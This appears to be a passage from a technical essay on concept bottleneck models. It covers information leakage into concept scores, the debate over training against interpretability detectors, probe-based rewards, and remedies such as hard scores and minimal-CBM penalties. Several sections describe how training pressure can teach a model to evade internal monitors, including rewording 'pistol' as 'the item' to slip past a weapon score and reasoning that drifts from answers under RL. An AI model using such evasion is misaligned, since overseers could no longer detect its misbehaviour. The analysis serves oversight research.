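Without a penalty, the named concept and the unnamed feature each contribute 0.5. At μ = 0.6, the named concept contributes 0.2 and the unnamed feature 0.8. The output is the same, but a reader of the explanation would think the concept mattered much less. Above μ = 1, the named concept's contribution turns negative, so the concept would appear to count against an output the model still produces.

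Small changes to the problem give different results:

| Training | Named, k | Unnamed, u | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Penalty on k, μ = 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Penalty on the behaviour, which lowers the total to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both penalties | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Penalty on k, with labels anchoring k at 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Reward for k, μ = −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

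Penalising the behaviour lowers both contributions equally. The named concept's score then falls to 0.2, as it does under the penalty on k, but here the behaviour has actually weakened. An auditor who saw only that score couldn't tell the two cases apart. Using both penalties improves the behaviour without fixing the explanation, because u exceeds k by μ whatever their total is.

The anchored row adds a term (λ/2)(k − 0.5)² with λ = 4, which gives k = 0.5 − μ/(2 + λ). A larger λ shrinks the distortion but never removes it. This differs from the cross-entropy example because the gradient of a squared loss falls to zero when k reaches its target, whereas the cross-entropy gradient still has magnitude λ when the score reaches 1.

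In a real model, labels constrain the score but not its contribution, which is the score times the head's weight. If the penalty applies to the contribution, the score can stay correct while the weight shrinks and the output comes to depend on the unnamed feature instead. The concept layer would then still detect weapons perfectly but have little effect on the output.

Without an unnamed feature, k has to be 1 whatever μ is, and the penalty has no effect. But if the penalty applies to the score and no labels constrain the score, the score can fall from 1 to 0.1 while the head's weight rises from 1 to 10, which leaves their product unchanged. A strict bottleneck has no side channel, but it still has other named concepts. If the trainer penalises only *names a weapon*, another score, such as *is about metalwork*, can take the place of u and carry the weapon information under the wrong name.

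In the last row, a named concept now accounts for 80% of the output. This is an improvement only if the score still measures that concept, and the calculation does not ensure that it does. The encoder could raise k by moving information from the unnamed feature into the named score, which is leakage.

### The most forbidden technique

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the best-known warning against this sort of training. He argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, and never on its method or on the technique that overseers use to analyse that method. Training on the technique teaches the model to defeat it, so overseers can no longer detect misbehaviour when they most need to. Experiments support part of this warning by showing that models trained against an internal detector can stop triggering it and still misbehave.

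The LessWrong post *Steerling-8B* applied the rule to Guide Labs' model. The post's understanding was that a loss aligned the model's scores with labelled concepts, which it called "an obvious example" of the forbidden technique. It also raised the concern that the concepts might have no causal effect on the model's decisions, and asked interpretability researchers for corrections.

There are two good replies. First, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the release announcement that the post discussed, describes a linear path from the concepts to the output, so a concept that contributes to a word does affect it, at least while the other parts stay fixed. Second, the loss compares scores with labels and doesn't reward low scores, so a model that hid its use of a concept by lowering the score would increase this loss.

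The objection still partly holds. Named concepts can be on the path to the output and still have little influence on it, or represent something other than what their names describe. Training on the labels also means they can no longer serve as an independent test. If the annotator misses weapons mentioned in slang, the model can learn to miss them too and still score well on new text labelled by the same annotator. An auditor would need concept labels from another source.

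Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues against treating all training on model internals as forbidden. He argues that all training applies pressure to some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that whether the pressure ruins a particular tool is an empirical question. He distinguishes adding a detector's score to the loss, where the gradient carries information about how to break the detector, from using the score as a reward without backpropagating through it. He also thinks the pressure matters less if the model has an acceptable way to do the task without breaking the detector, because the detector then only has to be harder to break than that alternative is to learn. If breaking the detector is the only way to do the task, it has to withstand any amount of pressure.

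Critics commenting on Nanda's post reply that overseers need a detector that has never been used in training, because if bad behaviour disappears after training on a model's internals, the internals may simply have become harder to read. Nanda answers that interpretability includes more than one tool, so a different kind of detector might still work after one fails. He is more worried about regularly retraining the detector during the training run, because that could make the concept impossible for any detector to find.

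A concept layer trained with labels is very close to a detector that is updated at every training step. If a trainer also penalises the concept scores, training on the labels keeps correcting those scores, while the penalty pushes the model towards whatever the corrected scores still miss. This seems to me the hardest case for a concept layer, and no experiment discussed here has tested it.

### Reading the score from a frozen copy

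In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Steven Byrnes (2026) agrees that the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. He defends a version in which the reward depends on an internal reading but doesn't update the part of the system that produces it, so no gradient directly undermines the reading's accuracy.

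He later corrected this in a footnote. Reinforcement learning can still strengthen a way of misbehaving that happens not to trigger the detector. Suppose a trainer reads *names a weapon* from a frozen copy of the chatbot, and the reward for each draft is its helpfulness minus that score:

| Draft | Helpfulness | Weapon score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that say "pistol" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
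| The same instructions, saying "the item" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A refusal | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Training moves the chatbot towards refusing if it never writes the second draft. If it writes that draft even occasionally, training makes the draft more common. The chatbot then writes more text that the frozen copy misreads, even though the copy hasn't changed.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tested a frozen copy on a different problem, false statements. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight chatbot from Google. A stronger model with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked claims in the chatbot's answers, and the researchers trained probes to predict its verdicts from the chatbot's activations. One pair of probes flagged claims that were probably false. The chatbot then had to maintain, retract or correct each one, and another pair of probes scored its retractions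 and corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance. The reward probes ran on activations from the frozen copy of the original chatbot, so no gradient could pass through them into the model being trained.

After 360 training steps, the whole system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original chatbot. Only 10 points of that reduction came from the trained chatbot making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer, which made later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also generated 32 candidate corrections and used the probes to choose among them. An untrained chatbot with the probes and inserted corrections made about 31% fewer false claims, so training with the reward accounts for only part of the 58% reduction. The trained chatbot made about as many checkable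 claims as before (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), so it hadn't improved just by saying less.

The effect on the probes' readings matters more for concept layers. Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose corrections, running the probes first on the original chatbot's activations and then on the trained chatbot's. The share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same both times. Goodfire's blog post about the experiment, *Features as Rewards*, concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations".

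This is encouraging, but the comparison used one training run and depended mainly on how the probes ranked candidates, so it could have missed a drop that affected every reading equally. After training, the probes for false claims detected 56% to 61% of them, and 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were false. These probes supplied no reward, so their performance is weak evidence of how well a detector works when training optimises against it. Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the final results, so neither step would reveal mistakes that Gemini makes consistently.

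Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) accepts that naively training through a probe makes the probe unreliable, and suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the answer, but its experiment is still the best evidence that an internal reading can stay reliable when used as a reward.

An internal reward can also fail when the features it is based on haven't changed. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) used features from a robot controller's activations to choose among possible actions. The chosen actions had much higher internal rewards than random ones, but the robot didn't succeed more often. The experiment involved no training, so the features were the same as before. They had been correlated with success, but they weren't a good guide to how to achieve it.

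A frozen copy of the model would only partly protect the concept layer. The trainer could take the *names a weapon* score from the copy, which would remove the direct incentive to lower that score in the live model. But the gradient that makes some words more likely would still pass through the live concept scores, as it does in ordinary safety fine-tuning, and could add leakage to them. Comparing both models' scores on the same drafts would show whether the live scores had drifted, but not which model's scores were right.

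### Evidence from written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may trust this text as they would a list of concept scores. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers prefer not to train written reasoning to "look nice", since overseers rely on it to notice problems. But reasoning can also stop matching the answers when it has no effect on the reward.

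Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained a model that answers questions about images, mostly about counting and spatial relations. For answers in the right format, they gave a reward of 1 if the answer was correct and 0.1 if it was wrong. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning before it. Accuracy rose during training, while consistency between reasoning and answer generally fell.

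The next reward gave credit only if the answer was correct and matched the reasoning, which preserved consistency. But combining this reward with training examples that included a right or wrong hint caused a problem. Following the right hints was an easy way to earn full reward, so the model learned that shortcut instead of learning to tell good hints from bad ones.

Zhao and colleagues note that they measured agreement between two pieces of text, not whether the reasoning caused the answer. A model could decide on an answer first, write reasons to match, and still earn full reward. They also found that results varied between training runs, sometimes by more than the effect of changing the training data.

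The comparison with concept layers depends on whether the output can bypass the explanation. Cutting the reasoning short in five existing image models never lowered accuracy by more than 2.3 percentage points on any of five benchmarks, and often raised it, so those models could evidently answer without much written reasoning. A strict bottleneck has to compute its output from its concept scores, but a side channel lets a model bypass them. The result therefore supports a narrower worry about models like Steerling-8B: rewarding only good answers may weaken the link between the named concepts and the output, even if nobody penalises a score.

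### Rewards for using the right concepts

Madsen and colleagues suggest, but haven't tried, training the model with rewards that depend on "which concepts it uses to decide" as well as on what it says. A trainer could, for example, reward a refusal only if the concept *names a weapon* contributed to it. These rewards would act on the chatbot's own concepts, whereas the reward models described earlier use named concepts to score replies.

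Such a reward is more ambitious than a concept loss because it concerns the reasons for an output. It is also harder to ground in labels, because an annotator can label whether a passage names a weapon but not how much that fact should have contributed to the word "Sorry". A reward for a large contribution would therefore act like the case in the last row of the table, and the named share could grow through leakage.

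A penalty on a named score is especially easy to satisfy in Steerling-8B, because the remainder makes up for any fall in the score. In the earlier "Sorry" example, a penalty that lowered the *names a weapon* score from 0.9 to 0.1 would cut its contribution from 1.8 to 0.2, but the model would still choose the same word with the same confidence. Only the concept loss and the random removal of parts of the remainder during training would work against this change.

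Penalising the remainder as well would close this route, but the information could still move into the unnamed concepts. To check whether the penalty changed the chatbot's behaviour or only its explanation, a trainer could train a new probe for weapons on the unnamed concepts and the remainder, before and after the run. If the probe became more accurate on the same texts while the named score fell, the information probably moved. The trainer would have to keep the probe out of the chatbot's training, since a reward based on it would put the same pressure on the probe.

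## Which training choices keep information from leaking?

Independent training keeps the task gradient out of the encoder but does not remove the small variations in soft scores. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) distinguishes an independently trained model from a *hard CBM*, which trains its head the same way but also rounds the scores at inference.

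### What rounding costs

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* compares the options on the same images. Concept accuracy was about 96% on birds and 98% on animals for every model with concepts, so the differences below are in how well the models do the task:

| Model | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, soft scores | 70.8% | 87.6% |
| Independent, soft scores | 63.9% | 85.2% |
| Joint, hard scores | 65.0% | 85.3% |
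| Independent, hard scores | 64.4% | 83.6% |
| Autoregressive, hard scores | 76.1% | 88.4% |
| Ordinary network | 91.9% | 89.3% |

Independent training lowered accuracy by about 7 points on birds. Rounding the scores as well caused no further loss on birds and a 1.6-point loss on animals. These small losses make sense because an independently trained head is trained only on exact 0s and 1s. A developer who has already accepted the loss from independent training therefore has little reason to keep soft scores.

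Rounding the concept scores protects less on its own. In a joint model with hard scores, the task gradient can still change which concepts the model marks as present, and Saralajew and colleagues found most of the extra species information in those marks. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds that hard scores can leak through irrelevant concepts, as they did when Mahinpei and colleagues used a hundred random concepts. Using a short list of relevant concepts limits this leakage.

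Rounding also discards the encoder's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues kept some of it by averaging many rounded predictions. On toy data whose concepts reveal nothing about the label, accuracy stayed near 50%, so the averaging didn't reintroduce the leak. But how often a score rounds to 1 still depends on the input, so the averages might leak information to the head on richer data.

### Predicting concepts one after another

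The autoregressive model in the table comes from Havasi and colleagues, who wanted hard scores without the loss of accuracy. An ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately. Theirs decides the concepts in order and takes the earlier decisions into account:

P(c₁, c₂, c₃ | x) = P(c₁ | x) × P(c₂ | x, c₁) × P(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂)

Suppose a garbled message is equally likely to be a request for pistol-making instructions or a remark about the weather. An ordinary encoder gives *names a weapon* and *asks for instructions* a probability of 50% each. The screener refuses only when both are present, so the probability of refusal should be 50%, but it comes out at 25% if the model treats the two concepts as independent. An autoregressive encoder that has marked the weapon as present will mark the instructions as present too, which gives the correct 50%. It therefore doesn't have to encode the connection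 between the two concepts in small differences between soft scores.

The design also has an optional side channel of unnamed yes-or-no variables for information that the concept list leaves out. The design's main drawback is that it is slow. Makonnen and colleagues explain that a correction to one concept has to affect the others, and the model works out those effects by repeated sampling. A later design avoids this by modeling all the concepts at once.

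On the bird data, the autoregressive model beat even the leaky joint model by 5 points. Some of this gain may come from the majority-vote labels, since an encoder that learns which labels occur together has in effect learned the species.

The clearest evidence that hard scores block leakage comes from Almudévar and colleagues' tests on simple objects whose concepts barely predict their shape. An autoregressive CBM classified only 24.2% of the shapes correctly, while an ordinary CBM got nearly all of them right. The autoregressive model's scores appeared to hold as much extra information as the ordinary model's, but that measurement seems to have used the scores before rounding, and the head receives only the rounded scores.

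### Penalising everything beyond the concept

Almudévar and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the *minimal* CBM, which keeps joint training and real-valued scores but adds the missing pressure towards minimality. For a yes-or-no concept, the score has a target of 3 when the label is "present" and −3 when it is "absent". The encoder computes a value f(x) and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The extra loss for each concept is the divergence between the score's actual distribution and the one its label predicts. With equal noise in both, this is

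penalty = γ × (f(x) − target)² / 2

where γ sets the strength. The noise matters because it puts a price on information. Suppose the encoder gives novelists' requests a value of 3.2 for *is fiction* and thin stories 2.8. The penalty is 0.2² / 2 = 0.02 nats when γ is 1, about as much as the concept loss charged for the gap between 0.99 and 0.95 in the earlier example. That gap could save the head nearly 0.693 nats. Here the noise almost hides the difference, so the score reveals only about 0.02 nats about the kind of request. To tell the two kinds apart 99% of the time, the values would have to be 4.7 apart, which would cost 2.7 nats.

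In general, the divergence is at least as large as the extra information in the score, and a leak can't reduce the task loss by more than the information it carries. So if γ is at least 1 and the head can already make full use of the true concepts, leaking can't lower the total loss. With an ordinary concept loss, no fixed λ guarantees this.

The experiments test how well this works. Some task-relevant properties are not on the concept list, but the scores can still carry information about them. In the table, "extra information" is the share of uncertainty about these properties that the scores remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal.

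| Penalty | Simple objects: extra information | Accuracy | Birds: extra information | Accuracy | CIFAR-10: extra information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Low | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| High | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

The penalty removed the extra information for the simple objects but removed little of it for CIFAR-10's photographs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the encoder's capacity matters. The penalty's use of squared error may also contribute. When an image leaves a concept uncertain, the value that minimises squared error is the average of the two targets, weighted by their probabilities. With targets of 3 and −3, a 70% chance of "present" gives 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2. So even under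 a strong penalty, the encoder still produces soft scores that vary with the image when concepts are uncertain. Concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 85%, which left plenty of uncertainty.

A low measurement can also be misleading. On a second set of synthetic images, a low penalty cut the extra information from 18.1% to 2.5%, yet the model still named every shape correctly. The measure covered floor and wall colour, so it could miss information about the shape.

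The minimal CBM makes interventions cleaner because the user knows which value to write in, either 3 or −3. The strongest penalty lowered concept accuracy by at most half a point.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* applies a related penalty to all the information that the concepts carry about the input, and rewards information about the output. For joint models with soft scores, bird accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.6%, and the older impurity score, OIS, fell by more than half. This is useful against inter-concept leakage. But task leakage is information about the output, which the loss rewards, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show that task leakage fell. Ordinary CBMs in these experiments also ended up more compressed than the penalised ones, so the improvement may not come from compression.

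### Turning a leakage measure into a loss

Moreau and colleagues penalise task leakage directly. They add the square of the CTL measure, without its cut-off at zero, to the joint loss of their model, f-CBM. Training requires calculating how a small change in each score would change this loss, which isn't possible when the information is estimated by counting examples in bins. They therefore estimate it from smooth curves fitted to the scores in each batch. The weight on the leakage loss starts at zero and rises during training, so that the model can learn the concepts first.

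The table compares f-CBM with an independently trained model that uses soft scores and a linear head.

| Data | Ordinary network | Independent: accuracy | CTL | f-CBM: accuracy | CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news (AG News) | 90.6% | 86.6% | 0.028 | 90.6% | 0.005 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 100.0% | 97.3% | 0.027 | 99.2% | 0.003 |
| News with pictures | 98.5% | 97.3% | 0.027 | 97.7% | 0.005 |
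| 15 bird species | 91.3% | 66.2% | 0.032 | 79.3% | 0.026 |
| 15 bird species, larger network | 95.8% | 72.3% | 0.025 | 85.3% | 0.045 |

On news and encyclopedia text, f-CBM had less measured leakage than independent training and scored within a point of the ordinary network. On birds with the larger network, it leaked more than the independent model, and its concept error was over three times as high. On the news with pictures, only f-CBM kept improving as the experimenters corrected more concepts. The independent model levelled off and then got slightly worse.

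However, f-CBM is trained and tested on the same measure, CTL, so it could do well on the test by moving information to where CTL can't detect it, such as combinations of scores. The loss also wouldn't correct the half-wrong scores in the eight-request example, because their CTL was zero.

Without the cut-off at zero, the loss can even encourage such scores. If the encoder detects fiction poorly, its score carries less information about the output than the true label does. The loss then rewards adding any information about the output to the score, even if that information is unrelated to fiction.

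Adding f-CBM's components to the independent model lowered its accuracy by 2% to 3%, so f-CBM's accuracy advantage over independent training must come from joint training. This gives some reason to suspect that the scores carry information that CTL misses, although joint training may simply let the head adapt to the encoder's mistakes, which would be harmless.

The measure also depends on which concept labels are treated as true. For the news pictures and the birds, these labels were similarity scores from models such as CLIP, so any information about the class already in the scores is not counted as leakage.

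### Passing on words instead of numbers

Concept names, unlike numerical scores, have no decimal places that could encode extra information. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual head with a frozen language model that takes concept names as input. For datasets with concept labels, the encoder passes on the name of every concept that scores above 0.5. The language model also gets a few solved examples and, optionally, a written description of each possible class, then picks the class that fits best.

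With a 70-billion-parameter language model, bird accuracy rose from 75.2% for the underlying CBM to 81.5%, close to the 82.5% of an ordinary network. Animal accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.4%. The concept predictions did not change, so the improvement came from the head. Much of it came from the class descriptions. With a smaller language model, adding them raised bird accuracy from 73.8% to 80.1%.

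Users can also correct this model in ways that a numerical head doesn't allow. For example, they can add a concept that was never on the list, such as a forward-arching feather on a bird's head. An auditor of the screener could add "the user holds a firearms licence" and see whether the decision changes.

He and colleagues say that words prevent leakage, but their model still has a numerical path. A conventional head first uses the soft scores to shortlist some of the 200 bird species, and the language model chooses only from that shortlist. The reported bird accuracies match those for a shortlist of two, so leakage in the scores could rule out 198 species before the language model chooses. Dropping the shortlist or computing it from rounded scores would close this path.

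The language model's own knowledge creates a second difficulty. Given *names a weapon* and *asks for instructions*, the model may refuse because of associations from its pretraining that no concept on the list describes. It has no fixed weight for each concept, so nobody can calculate in advance how much an edit will change the output. The model writes an analysis, but that reasoning may not be what produced the answer. This design makes the concept scores harder to misuse, but it also makes the head harder to interpret.

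### Removing the reasons to leak

To remove the causes of leakage, Parisini and colleagues recommend strong concept supervision, a complete concept list and a head that suits the task. Before training an encoder, a developer can check the list and the head with their test, which involves training several heads on the true concepts.

Tapli and colleagues suggest another early check on the concept list. They compute how strongly each image matches each concept, turn the 100 strongest matches into a probability distribution and measure its entropy. A relevant list should give a few strong matches and therefore low entropy. On ImageNet photographs, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for terms from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings, out of a possible 4.61. On bird images, it was 4.31 for relevant concepts and 4.49 for Roman law, so the check separates good lists from bad ones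 less clearly when all the images are alike. It also can't show whether a relevant list is complete.

A better head can reduce leakage. Moreau and colleagues replaced the linear head with a Kolmogorov–Arnold layer, which learns a curve for each concept instead of a single weight. A reader can plot these curves, and the layer adds up their values. On the dataset of news with pictures, this change halved the concept error and cut task leakage by 30%, while accuracy stayed at 98%.

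This head would help the screener less, because the screener's concepts are yes-or-no. A curve that receives only 0 or 1 can do no more than a weight, and a sum of separate curves still can't express "refuse when exactly one of two concepts is present". With soft scores, a curve could also respond to the gap between 0.95 and 0.99, which would barely affect the output of a linear head of ordinary size. For yes-or-no concepts, a small decision tree or a table of rules on hard scores would be a safer way to make the head more expressive.

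### Which parameters does safety fine-tuning change?

None of these experiments fine-tuned a model for safety, so the rest of this section is analysis based on which parts of a network an update can change and on the closest available tests.

Updating only the head is safest. The encoder stays the same, so the scores for a given input can't change, and neither can the meaning of a concept. But the head can learn to exploit leakage already in the scores. In the eight-request example, a head with a hidden layer could learn to answer the licence holder and refuse the thin story. An auditor who compared concept scores before and after tuning would find no difference, even though the head's rule had changed.

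Tapli and colleagues show how much a head can extract from fixed scores. They trained a linear head to imitate a classifier with access to the network's full activations. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rose from 82.3% to 85.5% with the same concept scores. Some of the improvement may come from better use of the concepts, but Tapli and colleagues say that such models need further checks for leakage. Hard scores would limit what the head can extract.

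In a chatbot, the concept scores stay fixed only until the new head picks a different word. That word becomes part of the input, so later scores can differ. Freezing the concept layer also doesn't keep the scores fixed if training updates the layers below it, because the concept layer then receives different activations.

If the encoder changes and the trainer has dropped the concept labels, the scores can drift from the concepts they are named after. The licence holder's scores start at 0.9 for *names a weapon*, 0.9 for *asks for instructions* and 0.1 for *is fiction*. The screener should answer, and the task gradient pushes all three scores equally hard. If each moves by 0.4, they all end at 0.5 and the total falls from 0.4 to −2. The screener now gives the right decision 88% probability, but all three scores are less accurate, and no term in the loss corrects them.

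*Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* (2026) reports the nearest test of how to prevent such drift. Its concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a trained network's activations into many features, so they aren't a concept layer. The paper measures drift as the average change in a concept's activation on the same inputs:

drift of concept j = average of |activation after tuning − activation before|

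In a small exploratory experiment, limiting weight changes along the directions of the concepts to be preserved did not control drift in those concepts. Keeping their activations close to the old values did, and it also reduced drift in concepts that the weight limit didn't cover. But anchoring every concept this way made the model worse at the new task than anchoring only the concepts unrelated to that task.

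This suggests that small weight updates don't guarantee stable concept scores. A trainer could instead run a frozen copy of the model on the same text and penalise differences between the two sets of scores. This needs no new labels, but it preserves any leakage in the frozen copy's scores. It also conflicts with safety training if those scores were wrong for concepts such as *names a weapon*.

The drift may reach concepts unrelated to safety. *DriftScope* (2026) examined image generators after fine-tuning, including some whose developers had tried to remove nudity, and found shifts in concepts well beyond the target. These models have no concept layer either, but the result is a reason to check every concept after safety training.

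Keeping the concept labels on the safety data works against drift, though the task gradient still pushes the model towards leakage. With λ = 1 and a label for every request, the licence holder's score for *is fiction* settled at 0.14, but if the trainer labels only one request in ten, the average λ is 0.1 and the score settles at about 0.81. The trainer could correct for this by giving the labelled requests more weight, as long as they include enough exceptions.

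Annotators also have to label the concepts without knowing the right output. An annotator who sees that the chatbot should refuse may be less willing to mark a thin story as fiction, and the label then carries information about the refusal. The closest test, Steerling-8B's instruction tuning, didn't settle whether leakage occurs. Adding the minimal CBM's penalty would discourage leakage more directly than increasing λ, at least where the text makes the concept clear.

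Finally, the update may change a side channel. Suppose safety training leaves the three concept scores unchanged but makes the side channel add 5 to the total for the pistol question. The total rises from 0.4 to 5.4. Setting both *names a weapon* and *asks for instructions* to zero removes 3.6, but the screener still refuses. The concept scores are as accurate as before and leak no more information than before, but they no longer decide the outcome.

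Skirzyński and colleagues give an example of how leakage measures fail here. They calculated CTL for four designs and got 0.052 for an ordinary CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, 0.108 for a probabilistic CBM and 0.002 for an energy-based CBM. The energy-based CBM appears to leak least because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. The figures come from a single training run, but the explanation doesn't depend on their exact size.

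The trainer can detect this change by computing Debot and Marra's independence score before and after tuning, separately for refusals. Freezing the side channel would prevent the change, but this is hard in a model like Steerling-8B because any update to the network below can change the remainder. Removing the side channel is more reliable, but Espinosa Zarlenga notes that it can greatly reduce accuracy.

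The table sets each remedy against the routes it closes. The costs come from different experiments, so they are not comparable between rows.

| Remedy | Route it closes | Route it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training, soft scores | Task gradient into the encoder | Small variations in the scores, which later training of the head can exploit | Birds: 70.8% to 63.9% |
| Independent training, hard scores | Task gradient and small variations within a score | Patterns of yes-or-no answers; class information in the labels | Birds: 70.8% to 64.4% |
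| Autoregressive encoder, hard scores | Small variations within a score; the need to hide links between concepts there | Patterns of yes-or-no answers; class information in the labels | Slower; no loss of accuracy against joint training |
| Minimal CBM penalty | Extra information in a score when the input makes the concept clear | Uncertain concepts; side channels | Birds: 77.6% to 73.5% at full strength |
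| CTL as a loss | Extra information about the output in any single score | Combinations of scores; wrong information in place of right | Within 1 point of an ordinary network on news and encyclopedia text, 10 to 12 below on birds |
| Concept names to a frozen language model | Numerical codes in the final choice | Soft scores behind the shortlist; the language model's own associations | More computation; a head without readable weights |
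| Complete concept list and suitable head | The main incentives to leak | Small variations in soft scores; encoder errors | More concepts to define and label |
| Anchoring scores to a frozen copy during tuning | Drift in what the scores mean | Existing leakage; side channels | Worse learning of the new task if it covers every concept |
| Removing the side channel | Loss of influence by the named concepts | Leakage within the scores | Often a large loss of accuracy when the list is short |
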